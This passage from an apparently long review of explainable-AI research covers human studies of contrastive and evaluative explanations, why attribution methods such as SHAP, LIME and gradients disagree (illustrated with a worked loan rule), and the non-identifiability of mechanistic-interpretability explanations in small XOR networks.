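| Contrast with a predicted human choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with a random choice | 41% | 54% | 54% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown afterwards | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw contrasts with a predicted choice learned more than people who saw unilateral explanations, by about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.35, 95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). But they made no better decisions while the AI was helping them, and they were just as likely to follow bad advice. The study's design may partly explain this. When the AI was wrong, it compared its suggestion with an even worse exercise, so the contrast didn't help participants find the right answer.

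It is less clear that choosing the right foil matters. The predicted foil beat the random one by a smaller margin (d = 0.26), which was not significant at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.09). Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise from the list usually suits the person in some respect. A contrast with the participant's own choice, which should be the ideal foil, did not produce significantly more learning than a unilateral explanation. Participants in that condition also felt less competent than those who saw the other kinds of explanation, apparently because they were told why their own answers were wrong.

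The experiment tested whether explanations teach people about exercise, not whether they reveal how an AI system works. The AI was simulated, and its wrong suggestions came from the model of ordinary people's choices, while the explanations still compared exercises by the expert's weights. The explanations for wrong suggestions therefore weren't faithful to how the system chose them.

### What people say they prefer

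Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, note that earlier tests of contrastive and selective explanations had given inconsistent results. Contrastive explanations had improved people's decisions in an emotion-recognition task, but elsewhere had failed to help people match their trust to the AI's reliability. To find out which explanations people value in which situations, they surveyed 698 people in 2022. Each participant read about one of six decisions, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation, and ranked six explanations of it.

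One of the six explanations was "complete", meaning it went through all the listed features, and another was a counterfactual. Two were contrastive: one compared the person with someone who got the opposite outcome, and the other with their own past. The last two described a similar person with the same outcome, one briefly and one at length.

Overall, the complete explanation came first on every measure, including trust, usefulness and how well it helped people understand the decision, although participants found it harder to pick out the important information in it. This seems to count against the claim that people want selected, contrastive explanations, but the ranking changed with the decision. For the refused loan, participants preferred the counterfactual ("You could have been granted a loan if you had been employed...") and the comparison with a successful applicant. For a driving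 app that predicted a late arrival, a comparison with an ordinary day did about as well as the complete explanation.

People also disagreed about comparisons. Of the 77 who mentioned them in written comments, 13 disliked all comparisons and 14 disliked being compared with other people, while 17 liked being compared with someone typical or similar. Giving everyone the same foil would therefore annoy some of them.

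Ahn and colleagues measured people's opinions of explanations rather than how people used them. Some participants judged by plausibility. One wrote of the loan that "not being employed is the most critical problem", and so favoured explanations that cited employment, but could not know whether the imaginary bank's system worked that way. Buçinca and colleagues, who measured both opinions and performance, found no correlation between how competent people felt and how much they had learned. Ahn and colleagues' survey is therefore weak evidence about which explanations help, though it does count against the idea that everyone finds a short contrast most natural.

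### What people read into true explanations

People can also draw false conclusions from a true explanation. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) reports that participants were good at understanding what explanations stated but struggled to recognise what the explanations left open. The types of explanation that were easiest to understand were among the most likely to mislead. Counterfactuals were harder to understand, but participants over-interpreted them less.

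*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, a 2025 paper by Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, proposes showing people two kinds of explanation so that each can correct the mistake the other may cause. In its hypothetical example, a model predicts a patient's risk of a heart attack. A feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the patient may conclude that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure together with more exercise would change the prediction, so the patient may conclude that those two factors matter most. Neither conclusion is warranted, even though both explanations are true. A patient who sees both explanations has the information needed to avoid both mistakes.

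Whether the patient would in fact avoid them is another matter, and a later study gives reason for doubt. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The participants saw three explanations of one applicant's score, first separately and then side by side:

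- a feature attribution;
- a counterfactual;
- a set of curves that showed how the score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed the same.

With each explanation, participants had to answer four questions, including which features had mattered most and what the applicant could change to get a higher score. None of the explanations could answer all four, but participants rarely noticed. All nine judged a feature's importance from the shape of its curve, although a steep curve shows only how sensitive the score is to changes in that feature. Seven assumed the features in the smallest successful change had been the most important. An applicant under the loan rule could make the same mistake by concluding from "you had no guarantor" that the guarantor mattered more than income and debt.

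Seeing all three explanations together did not reliably help. Participants tended to settle on one explanation they found intuitive and use it for everything. One participant misread the curves as a ranking of importance and took the feature attribution's apparent agreement as confirmation. Another couldn't make sense of the attribution and ignored it. A chatbot that answered questions by supplying the appropriate explanation did little better, because it never explained why people's earlier inferences were wrong.

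Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that points out when someone tries to get an answer from an explanation that can't provide it, says why, and offers an explanation that can. In an online study with 316 participants, who saw either a feature attribution or the curves, the chatbot significantly improved people's ability to recognise unsupported conclusions from both. Nine interviews can't show how common the original mistakes are, but the two studies together suggest that several valid explanations are not much use to someone who doesn't know which question each of them answers.

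### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller later doubted the usual arrangement, in which a system recommends an answer and then explains it. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) calls this "recommend and defend". In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Miller proposed "evaluative AI" instead. An evaluative system for doctors might list diseases A and C as the most likely and let the doctor call up the evidence for and against each, rather than announce that the patient has A. Miller still thought recommendations might be best in some settings, such as when an organisation makes a very large number of decisions.

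The first results were encouraging. In *Towards the New XAI* (2024), Le, Miller and colleagues built a system that scores how strongly each piece of evidence counts for or against a hypothesis. In their experiments, people who used it made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people who got a recommendation or only an explanation. But they were also slightly more likely than the recommendation group to ignore the AI when it was right.

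*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) did not find the same benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about them. He divided participants into five groups and measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the truth (1 if the person earned more than the median, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

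| What participants saw | Average Brier score | Average seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI's estimate only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| AI's estimate and the evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

The evaluative group had the worst average accuracy, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.154). The groups differed significantly in time, and all three that could see evidence took longer than those that couldn't.

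Several things could explain why the two studies disagree. Participants in the earlier one had only six facts to consider and sorted houses into three price bands. They also saw some of the evidence from the start, while Kornowicz's evaluative group had to press a button to see it. His AI model scored 0.178 on the same individuals, not much better than people working alone, so even perfect use of its evidence might not have helped much. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analysed two earlier studies of people working with AI and found that explanations can improve on people's unaided performance much more in some tasks than in others. It recommends testing people without explanations first, to find out what they are missing. The null result may therefore be due to the task as much as to evaluative AI.

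Only 63% of the evaluative group opened both sides of the evidence in every round. Kornowicz suggests that the others may have distrusted the AI or decided that the evidence wasn't worth their time. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) had participants record their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion, and found that their attention to an explanation depended on how surprising it was. This fits Miller's claim, in his original review, that people mostly ask why when something surprises them. He also warned that a system which explains every decision unprompted may distract its users. Some of the people who left evidence unopened may not have had a why-question to ask.

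## How do explanation methods give different correct answers about one output?

When Xuan and colleagues showed people several explanations of one credit score, most participants used an explanation to answer a question it could not answer. This mistake is easy to make because explanation software rarely labels its output with the question it answers. With a large model, it can also be hard to tell whether two different explanations are both correct.

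The loan rule is small enough to check by hand. It approves anyone who has a guarantor, or who has an income of at least 50 and a debt of at most 20. Suppose we change only the explanation method and keep the same rule and the same rejected applicant, who has an income of 40, a debt of 30 and no guarantor.

### Sufficient reasons and smallest changes

To find the sufficient reasons for the rejection (the smallest sets of values that guarantee it), we can fix some of the applicant's values and let the others vary:

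- Fixing only the missing guarantor is not enough, because a high income and a low debt would still secure the loan.
- Fixing the income and the debt is not enough, because a guarantor would secure the loan.
- Fixing the income and the missing guarantor is enough, whatever the debt.
- Fixing the debt and the missing guarantor is also enough, whatever the income.

So there are two sufficient reasons, {income, no guarantor} and {debt, no guarantor}. We could instead look for the smallest sets of values the applicant could change to get approved. There are also two of these, {guarantor} and {income, debt}.

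All four sets are correct explanations, but the two lists group the features differently. The guarantor is in both sufficient reasons, yet changing it alone is enough to change the decision. Income and debt are in separate sufficient reasons, but the applicant has to change both if the guarantor stays the same.

The lists are linked because a change can win approval only if it breaks every sufficient reason, since any reason left intact would still guarantee a rejection. Each successful change must therefore include at least one feature from each sufficient reason. Mathematicians call such a set a *hitting set*. The guarantor is in both reasons, so changing it is enough. A change that leaves it out must include income from one reason and debt from the other. The smallest hitting sets are therefore {guarantor} and {income, debt}, which are the same as the two changes.

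The reverse also holds. The smallest sets that include at least one feature from each of {guarantor} and {income, debt} are {income, guarantor} and {debt, guarantor}, which are the two sufficient reasons.

This duality holds for any model whose inputs can vary freely. A set of features S is sufficient if no change confined to the other features alters the output. In other words, S hits every change that alters the output, meaning that each such change involves at least one feature in S. Anyone with one complete list can therefore work out the other.

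A single item from either list is much less useful. For example, "Your income and the lack of a guarantor were enough for a rejection" is true, but it tells the applicant what made the rejection certain, not what would have got them the loan.

The *anchor* is a popular type of explanation related to the sufficient reason. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) define an anchor in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* as a simple rule that covers the input, together with the rule's precision, which is the share of cases it covers that get the same output. "Income under 50 and no guarantor" is a perfect anchor for the rejection because its precision is 100%.

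The precision of a looser anchor depends on who applies. The two lenders in the causal selection example use the same decision rule, but the first had many applicants without guarantors and few who failed the financial test, while the second had the reverse. "No guarantor" therefore has a precision of 30% at the first lender and 95% at the second.

### Shapley values against three baselines

Feature attributions measure how much each feature contributed to an output, which sufficient reasons and smallest changes don't. SHAP bases its attributions on the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. For a model, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the output for the applicant and the output for a baseline.

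Let the output be 1 for approval and 0 for rejection. For any set of features S, let v(S) be the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the baseline's. If N is the set of all d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. In words, start with the baseline and swap in the applicant's values one at a time, noting how much the output changes when feature i's turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order.

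Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list four requirements that only this formula meets in full. The shares must add up to the whole difference, interchangeable features must get equal shares, and a feature that never affects the output must get nothing. When two games are added together, each feature's share in the combined game must equal the sum of its shares in the two games.

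If the baseline is the applicant's cousin, who has an income of 60, a debt of 10 and a guarantor, the applicant's values can replace the cousin's in six orders.

| Order of the swaps | Swap that turns approval into rejection |
|---|---|
| Income, debt, guarantor | Guarantor |
| Debt, income, guarantor | Guarantor |
| Income, guarantor, debt | Guarantor |
| Debt, guarantor, income | Guarantor |
| Guarantor, income, debt | Income |
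| Guarantor, debt, income | Debt |

The guarantor changes the output in four of the six orders, and income and debt each change it in one. Their Shapley values are therefore −2/3, −1/6 and −1/6. The values are negative because all three factors lower the output. Two other baselines give different results.

| Baseline (income, debt, guarantor) | Income | Debt | Guarantor | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
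| 60, 10, none | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 | Why did you reject me but approve someone else who had no guarantor? |
| 40, 30, guarantor (the neighbour) | 0 | 0 | −1 | Why did you reject me but approve my neighbour? |
| 60, 10, guarantor (the cousin) | −1/6 | −1/6 | −2/3 | Why did you reject me but approve my cousin? |

In the first row, neither person has a guarantor, and the approval is lost as soon as either income or debt changes. Income and debt each come first in half of the orders, so each gets half the share. In the second row, only the guarantor differs, so it gets the whole share.

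All three results are correct. A baseline works like the contrast case in a why-question, and a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline always gets zero. Sarpong and Commey call this property "missingness", and it plays the same role for attributions as Lipton's Difference Condition does for verbal explanations. If the baseline were also rejected, all three features would get zero, because there would be no difference in output to explain.

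The shares describe how the rule's output changes from one particular case to another. A share of −1/2 for income does not mean that a better income would get the applicant halfway to a loan, because correcting income alone does not change the output.

### When the baseline is everybody

SHAP users often average over many baselines, such as a lender's past applicants. The same calculation then gives the following results for the two lenders, if having a guarantor is unrelated to passing the financial test:

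| Lender | Income | Debt | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (95% have no guarantor, 30% fail the test) | −0.34 | −0.34 | −0.04 |
| Second (30% have no guarantor, 95% fail the test) | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.69 |

These attributions give more weight to the causes people would probably select: the finances at the first lender and the guarantor at the second. This might suit a designer who wants explanations that people find natural. But an applicant to the first lender who saw −0.04 next to "guarantor" could easily conclude that finding one would barely help, when in fact it would have secured the loan.

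Methods also differ in how they fill in the features that a calculation leaves out. An *interventional* value function draws them from the data regardless of the values of the features it keeps, while a *conditional* one draws them only from cases that match those values. Sarpong and Commey note that the two agree only when the features are independent.

Suppose every applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 30, half have a guarantor, and those with guarantors are exactly the people from the north of the city. Our applicant lives in the south. Interventional Shapley values give the guarantor −1/2 and the postcode 0. Conditional Shapley values give each −1/4, because the postcode alone is enough to predict the rejection.

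The rule doesn't use the postcode, so "your postcode counted against you" would be false. The conditional result is still correct as a measure of how much each fact would help someone predict the decision. Software that reports only "the SHAP value" leaves the reader to guess what that value measures.

### The disagreement problem

Practitioners noticed that explanation methods differed long before anyone worked out why. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named and measured the phenomenon in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*.

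They first interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable, and looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the outcome. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

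Krishna and colleagues turned these remarks into six measures. *Feature agreement*, for example, is the share of the top features that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* also requires those features to be in the same positions. (Alice's two SHAP lists have a feature agreement of zero, since their top three features are all different.)

They then compared six methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values. The other four (Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients) use gradients, which measure how steeply the output changes with each input. The four data sets covered criminal defendants (COMPAS), German credit applicants, news articles and photographs. The models ranged from logistic regression to deep neural networks.

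| Data and model | Methods | Result |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, neural network | All 15 pairs | 14 pairs had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
| News, recurrent neural network | Most pairs, top 11 words | Rank agreement below 0.1 |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | LIME and KernelSHAP, on regions of the image | Rank correlation of 0.90 |
| Photographs, ResNet-18 | Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, on pixels | Rank correlation of 0.001 |

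Random sampling probably explains little of this, because Krishna and colleagues ran the sampling methods until more samples made no significant difference, or used far more samples than earlier work had recommended.

On the tabular data, Vanilla Gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient times Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients, and both multiply a gradient by the input's distance from a baseline. Methods from different pairs disagreed much more. We would expect this pattern if much of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things.

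The loan rule shows how a gradient can differ from a Shapley value when both are correct. Raising the applicant's income from 40 to 41 doesn't change the output, and neither does lowering the debt from 30 to 29, so both gradients are zero. The income gradient correctly shows that a *slightly* higher income would not have helped. This is consistent with a Shapley value of −1/2, because that value compares the applicant with someone who earns 60.

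Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They showed 25 data scientists, engineers and researchers five pairs of explanations that disagreed strongly, and asked which they would rely on. Participants picked KernelSHAP in 67% of disagreements and Gradient times Input in 7%. In about a third of their reasons, they cited a method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said one explanation matched their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

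Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them used rules of thumb (such as picking a favourite method), five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested a measure such as fidelity. The paper reports that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were unsure, which is 12 of these 14 people.

The study asked participants which explanation they would rely on, but not for what purpose. One of the options was "It depends", which may have been the best answer because no purpose was given.

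*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trained models whose explanations disagree less, with the amount of disagreement as an adjustable setting. These models may be easier to work with, but they replace the original model, so they don't show what a disagreement between its explanations meant.

### Different questions or poor estimates?

Sarpong and Commey argue that many reported disagreements compare different quantities, so it would be strange if the methods agreed. They trace attributions to five choices that users rarely see:

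- the value function, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the baseline;
- the path from baseline to input, for methods that add up gradients along the way;
- the altered inputs that a method tries out;
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass shares of the output back through a network's layers.

Integrated Gradients can give different correct attributions for the same output, depending on the baseline. A simple example is a model that multiplies two inputs, f = x₁x₂, with both inputs equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the method attributes 1/2 to each input. With a baseline of (1, 0), it attributes 0 to the first input and 1 to the second.

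They propose four steps for investigating a disagreement:

1. Check that both methods explain the same number (a probability or a raw score, for instance) and divide the input into the same features.
2. Compare their value functions and baselines.
3. Estimate the approximation error of each method by running it with a much larger computing budget.
4. Report a substantive disagreement only if nothing in the first three steps accounts for it.

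The third step is necessary because software often can't calculate Shapley values exactly. An exact calculation with d features requires trying 2ᵈ combinations. Sarpong and Commey consider this generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so many programs use a random sample of the combinations.

Suppose a program compared the applicant with the cousin but drew only three orders at random, with repeats allowed. In about 15% of runs, it would rank income or debt above the guarantor. Those rankings are mistakes, and they become rare as the program draws more orders. Drawing more orders will not remove the difference between the cousin's row and the neighbour's row, because both rows are correct.

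If Alice's two SHAP lists differ only because sampling made the estimates unstable, she needs one better estimate. Showing her both lists would not give her two valid explanations.

An estimate can also be stable but wrong. Sarpong and Commey consider the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), which climbs steeply and then levels off. Between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, the output rises by 0.993, and Integrated Gradients recovers that figure if it adds up the gradient over many small steps. With a single step that uses only the gradient at the input, where the curve is almost flat, it gives 0.034 on every run. Fixing a program's random seed similarly makes its runs agree without making them accurate.

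Showing several explanations on one screen doesn't distinguish between these possibilities. In *XALIGN*, Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026) display the decision rules inside a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) beside attributions from LIME, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for trees. They treat contradictions as something to investigate, not errors to remove. Three specialists who tried the system found it useful for avoiding too much trust in predictions, though the one without a background in XAI found it harder to connect the rules to the attributions.

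TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP could differ on that screen because of sampling, or because they fill in absent features differently. Either could differ from LIME simply because LIME measures something else. The display also shows how many rules mention a range of values, but not how many cases follow those rules, so Kathirgamanathan and colleagues warn that a high count doesn't imply a large effect.

### Regions where explanations agree

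In *GRANITE*, Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026) look for parts of the data where different explanations agree. They attribute disagreement to interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and to dependence, where features tend to go together in the data.

They illustrate both with the model

f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄,

where X₂ and X₃ are each equally likely to be 1 or −1, X₁ averages zero, and X₄ tends to follow X₃. The effect of X₁ is 3X₁ when X₂ is 1 and −3X₁ when X₂ is −1. A method that averages over X₂ therefore finds that X₁ has no effect at all. A method that keeps X₂ at its actual value credits X₁ with the whole of 3X₁X₂. If we look only at cases where X₂ is 1, both methods give 3X₁.

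The methods disagree about X₄ in a different way. An interventional method attributes 2X₄ to it. A conditional method also adds an amount for X₃, because X₄ carries information about X₃. That amount disappears when we compare only cases with the same X₃.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that if two methods fill in absent features in the same way, any difference between their attributions for a feature is a weighted sum of interactions involving that feature. So if two interventional methods disagree only because they treat interactions differently, the model must contain interactions. Their disagreement then reveals a fact about the model, which counts against part of Sarpong and Commey's claim that a disagreement between methods that make different choices "reflects the choices, not the model". Similarly, the three Shapley results for the loan rule together show that there are two routes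 to a loan, which none of them shows alone.

The GRANITE algorithm splits the data step by step, like a decision tree, and picks the splits that most reduce disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on models that predict hourly bicycle rentals. People mostly rent bicycles at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so a single curve for the time of day describes neither pattern well. The table shows how much of the original disagreement remained for one model, a set of gradient-boosted trees.

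| Explanations compared | After one level of splits | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature's effect in individual cases and its average effect | 30% | 12% | 4% |
| A feature's average effect, with and without allowing for dependence | 36% | 16% | 11% |
| A feature's overall importance, with and without allowing for dependence | 26% | 6% | 3% |

The method works best when effects change abruptly. If they change smoothly, it may need so many regions that the result is no longer easy to understand.

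Explanation methods can also agree without answering the applicant's question. Suppose we split the lender's applicants by whether they have a guarantor, then split those without one by income. Our applicant falls in the group with no guarantor and an income below 50. The rule rejects everyone in that group, so every attribution measured within it is zero and all the methods agree. But the applicant wanted to know why the rule rejected them rather than approving them, and the group contains no approvals to compare with.

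### Building a set of explanations

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, sets out to collect many explanations instead of reconciling them. The method borrows its name from the *Rashomon set*, the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.)

A *Rashomon Explanation* is a set of explanations. Each must be within a distance θ of the true explanation, and a model that receives it as part of its input must predict almost as well as the best model. Li calls an explanation "faithful" if it is close to the true relationship between features and outcomes in the data. This differs from accurately describing how one particular model produced its output.

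Li uses language models to build the set of explanations. One model writes an explanation, a second uses it to predict outcomes, and a third revises the instructions when the predictions are wrong. The system varies the explanations by hiding a random 20% of the features in each round and starting parallel runs from differently worded prompts.

In a preliminary test, GPT-4o predicted simulated credit scores with a typical error of 5.97 points when it had no explanation. The error fell to 3.36 when the explanation was the true formula with 10% noise, and to 0.81 when it was the exact formula. So an explanation can improve predictions even if it is slightly wrong.

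Li's first theorem applies to a simplified explanation that predicts almost as well as the truth overall, with losses that differ by at most ε₀, but does worse by at least δ on some group of cases. If cases from that group replace a fraction λ of the population, the explanation's loss will exceed the truth's by at least λδ − ε₀.

For example, the explanation "the lender rejects people without guarantors and nobody else" is right about 98.5% of applicants at the second lender. It is wrong only about the 1.5% who have good finances and no guarantor. If people like them replaced 30% of the applicants, the explanation would be wrong about 31% of applicants.

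The other theorems support the idea of a set:

- The closer an explanation is to the truth, the tighter the limit on how much accuracy its model can lose. If B is the largest possible loss and D measures how far the data implied by the explanation diverge from the real data, the model's excess loss is at most 2B√(D/2).
- Under certain assumptions, the set is very likely to contain at least one explanation.
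- Under further conditions, Li's system finds the whole set.

The second result makes the strong assumption that a badly unfaithful explanation can't lead to a near-optimal model by accident. In the city where only northerners have guarantors, an explanation based on postcodes would predict every rejection. It might count as faithful to the pattern in the data, but it would misdescribe the rule.

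Each explanation in Li's set guides a different model, and the set as a whole describes a pattern in a population. The theorems therefore don't show that one output of one model has many valid explanations. Li's title also doesn't apply to every explanation. "You had no guarantor" describes only this applicant, so it remains true of this rejection however the population changes.

### What a correct explanation reveals about other cases

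An explanation that makes no claim about other cases may also be of little help in predicting them. Günther and colleagues make this idea precise. Before seeing an explanation, a person knows the model's output for one input and perhaps something about what kind of model it is. Many models fit that knowledge, and the explanation may rule some out. They call an explanation *informative* if the remaining models allow fewer patterns of outputs than before on a random sample of other inputs.

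Proofs show that SHAP values and anchors are not informative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but become informative if the tree's depth has a low enough limit. Counterfactuals are not informative if the model could be any differentiable function, but become informative if there is a limit on how steeply its output can change.

Suppose our applicant learns that a guarantor would have secured the loan, but knows nothing else about the lender's system. For all the applicant knows, the system makes an exception for people who earn 41. The explanation is a valid answer to the applicant's question, but the applicant can't reliably use it to predict the result for someone who earns slightly more. If the applicant also knew that the lender used a short rule with three inputs, the same explanation would rule out many possibilities.

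Günther and colleagues extend their negative results to any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them does not solve the problem. They suggest giving people additional information about the model, such as how stable its outputs are when the inputs change slightly.

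## When do two explanations conflict?

The explanations of the loan rule in the previous section were all correct, and they differed because they answered different questions. But two explanations can also give contradictory answers to the same question about the same model, and then at least one of them is false. Two explanations of the same model conflict if they imply different outputs or internal states under the same intervention on its inputs or internal values.

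On this test, the two original explanations for the rejection are compatible. "You had no guarantor" implies that the rule would have approved the same applicant with a guarantor. "Your income was too low and your debt too high" implies that it would have approved the applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 10. These predictions concern different interventions, and both are true of the rule. The claim that *only* the guarantor mattered would conflict with the second explanation, because it implies that better figures would have changed nothing.

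Suppose two engineers disagree about which program the lender uses to run the rule. Ana thinks it stops as soon as it finds a guarantor, and Ben thinks it always checks both routes to a loan. If the applicant had a guarantor, Ana's account implies that the program would never read the income, and Ben's implies that it would. They can't both be right, but the two programs give the same outputs, so someone has to look inside the lender's program to settle the matter.

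### Looking for the algorithm inside a network

A neural network has no source code that describes its reasoning. It has layers of simple units called *neurons*, each of which computes a number (its *activation*) from the numbers in earlier layers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to work out the steps of the network's reasoning from these neurons. A complete explanation of this kind describes an algorithm and where in the network it runs.

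*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) investigates whether only one explanation meets the field's own standards. Most of the networks in the study learned simple logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The networks were small enough for a computer to try very many possible explanations.

Some researchers start by locating a *circuit*, a part of the network that still gives the right outputs when they remove everything else. Then they interpret each of its neurons, in this case as a logic gate such as AND or OR. The interpretation is consistent if some threshold separates the activations that stand for 1 from those that stand for 0, and the gates then give the right value at every step.

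Other researchers start with a candidate algorithm, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both", and look for neurons that carry its intermediate values. Suppose a neuron seems to carry the value of "at least one input is 1". They run the network on the inputs 0 and 0 and record the neuron's activation. Then they run the network on 1 and 0, but set the neuron to the recorded activation. In the algorithm, the same swap makes "at least one input is 1" false, so the output changes from 1 to 0. If the network's output changes too, the algorithm and the network match on this trial. The share of matches over all pairs of inputs is called the intervention interchange accuracy, and a score of 1 means that the algorithm and the network are perfectly *causally aligned*.

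### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Neither approach led to a single answer. The table gives the counts for two XOR networks, each with two hidden layers of three neurons.

| What was not unique | Standard | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The circuit | No errors when run alone | 85 circuits | 59 circuits |
| The interpretation of a circuit | Consistent gates for all its neurons | 536 per circuit, on average | 1,936 per circuit, on average |
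| The algorithm | Perfect causal alignment | Both of the 2 tested | 4 of the 56 tested |
| The location of an algorithm | Perfect causal alignment | 159 locations for the 2 algorithms | 12 locations for the 4 algorithms |

The first network had 45,543 combinations of a circuit and an interpretation. This is an example of *non-identifiability*, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

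Méloux and colleagues then trained many more networks, with two to five neurons in each hidden layer. As the networks grew, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first approach and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first approach. These medians leave out networks where the search found nothing. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one aligned location. The true circuit counts are even higher, because the search skipped circuits that used more than about 70% of the network.

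Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four functions. Networks trained to a much lower error still had many explanations, so imperfect training is not the main reason there were so many.

Nobody can list every circuit in a large network, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a bigger network, which distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s. If the earlier layers contain even one working circuit, each of the 3,209 could combine with it to form a full circuit. This suggests that the problem persists in bigger networks, though this one was far simpler than a large language model.

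### How many of them really conflict?

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same goal and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in algorithm or location. This definition is broader than the test of conflict above, and some pairs of explanations for the second network meet the definition but don't conflict.

It also has pairs of interpretations that conflict. Two interpretations of one of its circuits are identical except for the last step, where the output neuron reads two earlier neurons, P and Q. According to one, the output is 1 whenever P is off. According to the other, the output is 1 only when P is off *and* Q is on. In normal use this difference never shows, because Q is always on when P is off. But if a researcher forced both neurons off, the output would have to be 1 under the first interpretation and 0 under the second. The interpretations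 therefore conflict, and this experiment would refute one of them.

By contrast, two of the four aligned algorithms use the same neurons and express the same rule. One is "the inputs are not both 1, and at least one is", and the other is "it is false that either both inputs are 1 or neither is". They differ only in having true and false swapped at the intermediate steps, so they predict the same output whatever anyone does to those neurons.

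Explanations that cite different circuits need not conflict either. "This part of the network can compute XOR by itself" may be true of many parts, just as a guarantor and good finances can each be enough for a loan. Two such explanations conflict only if they include a further claim, for example that the network relies on this part and no other. The figure of 45,543 therefore probably overstates the conflict, although the example of P and Q shows that some conflict is real.

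### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues leave this question open. If people only want to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough. Critics of one alignment method pointed out that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. The method's defenders replied, among other things, that its explanations were still useful for prediction and control. Méloux and colleagues think the two sides mostly had different goals.

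They also compare the situation to classical mechanics, which has Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations. The two describe different underlying entities but predict the same experimental results, so no experiment could show that one is right and the other wrong.

Uniqueness matters more to someone who wants to know how the network actually produced its output, because a valid answer to that question has to be faithful. Preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in the experiments, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different account. They suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, or checking it against several criteria.

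### Dead salmon and random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the photographs. The analysis made a very large number of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem, because many of its methods find convincing explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper distinguishes four ways in which explanations fail:

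- *Estimation error*: the result varies with chance factors, such as the random seed or the sample of data.
- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- *Claim mismatch*: researchers measure one thing and make a claim about another. For example, they may show that a network's activations contain information about a concept, and conclude that the network uses it.

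The proposed remedy is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first decide which facts about the network it should predict, what kinds of explanation to consider and how to measure mistakes. The error of an explanation *e* is then

L(e) = E[D(true answer, answer according to e)],

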